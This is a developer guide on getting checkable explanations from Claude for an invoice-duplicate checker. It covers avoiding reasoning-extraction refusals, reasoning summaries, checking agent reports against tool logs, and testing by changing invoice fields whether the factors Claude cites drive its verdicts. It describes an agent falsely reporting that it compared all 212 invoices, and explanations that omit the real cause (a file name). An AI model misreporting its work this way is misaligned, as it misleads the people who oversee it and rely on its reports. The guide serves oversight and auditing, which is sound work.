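Removing the reasoning field shouldn't make the verdicts worse, because Claude's recent models can reason in the trace. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends step-by-step prompting only as a fallback when thinking is off, and warns that several newer models may decline such prompts. A developer who wants more careful work can raise the effort setting, which makes Claude reason more, or add an instruction such as "think thoroughly", neither of which asks for a copy of the trace.

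The firm replaces its prompt with this one: *Put "duplicate" or "clear" in a "verdict" field. In an "evidence" field, give the number of the earlier invoice and copy the entries that match. In an "explanation" field, tell the accounts clerk in two sentences why these entries support the verdict, and mention anything that points the other way.*

### Explaining an answer and reproducing the reasoning

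The two kinds of request can produce much the same text. If Claude's trace for invoice 4471 is only a line or two about matching entries, a short explanation may repeat most of it. But a user who asks "What did you think before you decided?" is asking about the trace, while one who asks "Why is invoice 4471 a duplicate?" is asking about two invoices, and someone who had never seen the trace could answer that.

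Anthropic's documents differ on which requests for an explanation are acceptable. In its guide to refusals, Anthropic says that the category covers requests to reproduce the reasoning, and that customers can still ask Claude to explain its answer. But *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns against telling the model to "explain its internal reasoning" in the reply. Many people write "explain your reasoning" when they mean "explain your answer", and that wording seems acceptable under the guide to refusals but risky under *Prompting Claude Fable 5*.

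The Fable 5 guide may be out of date. It says these refusals cause more requests to fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, while the guide to refusals recommends no substitute model for them. Developers don't need to know which guide is right, because a prompt that asks about the invoices without mentioning reasoning or thinking is consistent with both. It is less clear whether phrases such as "walk me through how you decided" will be refused, and the only way to find out is to try them.

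### What OpenAI and Google advise

OpenAI's current advice leads to similar requests for a different reason. One sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes the instruction "Do not copy or closely paraphrase your reasoning" for writing the final answer. OpenAI recommends this for clearer prose, because on longer tasks the model can carry shorthand from its reasoning trace into its reply. In another sample prompt, OpenAI asks the model to give users enough context to follow its reasoning, so the company doesn't seem to object to the word "reasoning" itself.

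The guide doesn't list wordings that OpenAI's models decline. But OpenAI protects "the model's internal record for working through a task", and the firm isn't asking for that when it asks about two invoices, so the new prompt should be acceptable to OpenAI as well.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also has a good pattern for explanations that people can check. GPT-6 Astra sometimes stopped work because of an instruction in a skill file. When this happens, the guide suggests having the model name the file, quote the instruction, briefly explain how it applies, and separate what the file requires from the model's own interpretation.

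The firm could use the same pattern if Claude held an invoice under the firm's payment policy. A clerk can search the policy for the sentence Claude quoted in a few seconds and, if it is there, judge whether it covers this invoice. To find out whether the sentence made Claude hold the invoice, the firm would have to delete the sentence from the policy and run the invoice again.

In *Instruct the model to explain its reasoning*, Google Cloud still recommends the older style, which is to add "Explain your reasoning" to a prompt or to ask for structured output with the thinking steps in a field called "think". That template is one of the forms that lead to refusals from Claude.

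Google Cloud says that printing the thinking process gave a more thorough response and taught the developer more about how the model generated it. Its own example casts doubt on the second claim. The model has to interpret a sentence about a chef who put a chicken in the oven "because it looked pale". In the output that Google prints, the "answer" field comes before the "think" field. A model writes from beginning to end, so it had already written its answer when it produced the four steps under "think", which makes them an after-the-fact explanation. If "think" had come first, the steps could at least have influenced the answer.

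### Getting a reasoning summary

A developer can get a reasoning summary from one of Anthropic's recent models by adding `"display": "summarized"` to the request's thinking settings. This costs nothing extra. If Claude answers a simple request without writing a reasoning trace, no summary arrives. Asking Claude to repeat the summary won't work, because Claude never receives it.

To get a reasoning summary from OpenAI's models, the developer sets `summary` to `auto` in the reasoning settings. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says this selects the most detailed summary available. The developer's organisation may have to verify its identity first. The summary can be empty, so it is worth checking that it contains text. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes `concise` summaries that came back empty on models including GPT-5.2 and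 GPT-5.4, while `auto` and `detailed` still worked. An empty summary therefore doesn't show that the model answered without reasoning.

For invoice 4471, the summary might show that Claude compared the amounts and found the same purchase order but different invoice numbers on the two invoices. That gives the firm a rough idea of what Claude worked on. But the summary may omit a brief remark that changed the verdict, so a factor missing from it may still have mattered. A factor that appears in the summary but not in Claude's explanation is more useful, because the firm can test whether it affected the verdict.

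If the firm needs whole traces, it can run an open-weight model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asks anyone who hosts the model to return the full trace unless the developer opts out. This might suit a firm that has to file the model's working for every decision. But it wouldn't help with invoice 4471, because a trace from gpt-oss can't show why Claude marked that invoice. The trace may also leave out part of how gpt-oss reached its own verdicts.

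### Checking a list of actions against the log

Suppose Claude works as an agent and searches the firm's ledger itself. Anthropic notes that its recent models may go straight from one action to the next without describing them, and suggests asking for a quick summary of the work at the end. The firm asks for one, and Claude reports that it compared invoice 4471 with all 212 earlier invoices from the supplier.

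The firm's software logged every search. According to the log, Claude ran one search, received the first 50 of the 212 results, and never requested the rest. The auditor can therefore prove that the report is wrong without knowing how Claude works. If the auditor had only asked Claude whether it was sure, its answer would have been much weaker evidence.

To prevent made-up status reports, Anthropic recommends an instruction that begins "Before reporting progress, audit each claim against a tool result from this session." (A tool result is what comes back when the model runs a search or another program.) The instruction also tells Claude to report only work it can point to evidence for, to label anything unverified as such, and to admit failed tests and skipped steps. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated made-up reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

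That is encouraging, but Anthropic gives no figures, and its advice is for Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The firm should still compare a sample of reports with the log. It could give this job to another copy of the model that sees the report and the log but not the conversation. Anthropic says separate checkers with a fresh context tend to do better than a model that criticises its own work.

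Some developers ask for a running log of reasoning because they want to see what an agent is doing while it works. Anthropic offers progress updates for this purpose on several recent models. Between actions, Claude writes short notes about what it has just found and what it will do next. Customers see a shortened version of each note, and Claude may skip some, so the software's own log is the better record.

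A log can also disprove an explanation. If Claude says the amounts on invoices 4471 and 4388 match, but the log shows it never opened 4388 or received its contents from a search, Claude can't have compared them. If it did open 4388, the log doesn't show which entry influenced its answer.

### Checking the justification

In reply to the new prompt, Claude gives the verdict "duplicate". As evidence, it names invoice 4388 and copies two matching entries, the amount of £1,284.50 and purchase order 2093. It explains: *Both invoices bill the same purchase order for the same amount, 12 days apart. The invoice numbers differ, which could mean a second delivery.*

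The clerk opens both invoices and finds that every entry is as Claude described it. Claude did not invent the match, but the matching entries may not be enough to show a duplicate. If purchase order 2093 was for two deliveries at £1,284.50 each, the firm owes both amounts, and Claude's verdict is wrong even though every detail in its explanation is accurate. The clerk can settle this by checking the order and the delivery notes, and knows to look there from having asked Claude for any evidence against a duplicate.

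Once the clerk has done this, the firm knows whether to pay, but not whether the purchase order number affected Claude's verdict.

### Changing the purchase order in 50 cases

To answer the supplier, the firm needs to test that. It randomly selects 50 of last month's "duplicate" verdicts in which Claude's explanation gave the purchase order number as the main reason. On each new invoice, it replaces the number with that of another open order from the same supplier. It leaves everything else unchanged, including the earlier invoice, and submits the changed version in a new conversation. If the explanations are right, most of the verdicts should change to "clear".

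The replacement has to be a genuine order number, because Claude might object to an invalid one for a different reason. If the number appears more than once on the invoice, the firm has to change it everywhere. The firm also resubmits all 50 invoices unchanged to see how many verdicts change by chance.

| Version of the 50 invoices | Still "duplicate" | Now "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46 | 4 |
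| New purchase order number | 19 | 31 |

The new number changed 62% of the verdicts and chance alone changed 8%, a difference of 54 percentage points. With only 50 invoices, the true effect could plausibly be between about 40 and 70 points. The purchase order number clearly influences Claude's verdicts, but it decided only about half of the cases in which Claude called it the main reason.

If 47 verdicts had changed, the firm could have treated the number as a reliable guide to why Claude marks invoices like these. If only 5 had changed, about as many as by chance, it would have had no evidence that the number mattered. With 31, it has a useful lead for the clerk, who should look at the purchase order first. But the firm shouldn't tell a supplier that the number was why it held a payment unless it has tested that invoice several times.

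On the 19 invoices that stayed "duplicate", the matching amount may have been enough by itself, so the firm changes the amount on those too, and 12 become "clear". On these 12, the matching amount was enough to keep the verdict after the order number changed. The order number might also have been enough by itself, and the firm could check by restoring it and changing only the amount.

The other 7 are still marked "duplicate", although neither entry that Claude cited matches any more, so something else must be responsible. The firm reads the reasoning summaries for these 7 and finds that two mention the name of the attached file, which contains the word "copy". All 7 file names contain it, because the invoices all come from the packaging supplier, whose billing software adds "copy" to every file it sends. When the firm renames the files and keeps its other changes, 6 of the 7 become "clear".

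None of Claude's explanations had mentioned the file name. The firm found the pattern by searching through the cases that didn't fit, where a coincidence can easily look like a cause, so it should confirm the result on other invoices. It could take 50 that Claude had marked "clear", add "copy" to the file names and count how many Claude then marks as duplicates, again running an unchanged set for comparison. If the test confirms the effect, the firm can give the supplier a true answer and remove file names from what it sends to Claude.

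### If a harmless request is still declined

A refusal can be easy to miss because it doesn't register as an error. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a developer submits requests in bulk, Anthropic lists the declined ones as succeeded. If the firm's software treats an empty reply as "no duplicate found", it will pay the invoices in those requests unchecked. The software should look for the refusal code in every response and send the affected invoices to a clerk.

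If a reasonable request keeps failing, the firm can take these steps:

1. **Read the category.** The advice here applies to "reasoning_extraction". If Claude instead declines in an ordinary written reply, the model itself has refused, and rewording the request around the invoices may be enough.
2. **Search everything that Claude receives.** Look for words such as "reasoning", "thinking", "scratchpad" and "trace" in the standing instructions, skills and tool descriptions.
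3. **Remove the request from the conversation.** Anthropic warns that Claude will go on refusing if the message that caused the refusal stays in the history. The developer can delete it, rephrase it or start a new conversation. If Claude had written part of a reply before the refusal, the developer should discard that part.
4. **Change the prompt before trying again.** Automatic retries of the same prompt cost money and use up the customer's request limit.
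5. **Contact support.** If Claude also declines the reworded request, Anthropic asks customers to report it with the request ID, the reference number that comes with each response.

In the meantime, the clerk can open a new conversation, paste in the details of both invoices and ask whether they bill for the same delivery. Claude can answer that without a record of its earlier reasoning. The test on the 50 invoices can also go ahead, because it depends only on the verdicts. If Claude gives no explanation that suggests what to change, the firm can start by changing the entries a clerk would compare.
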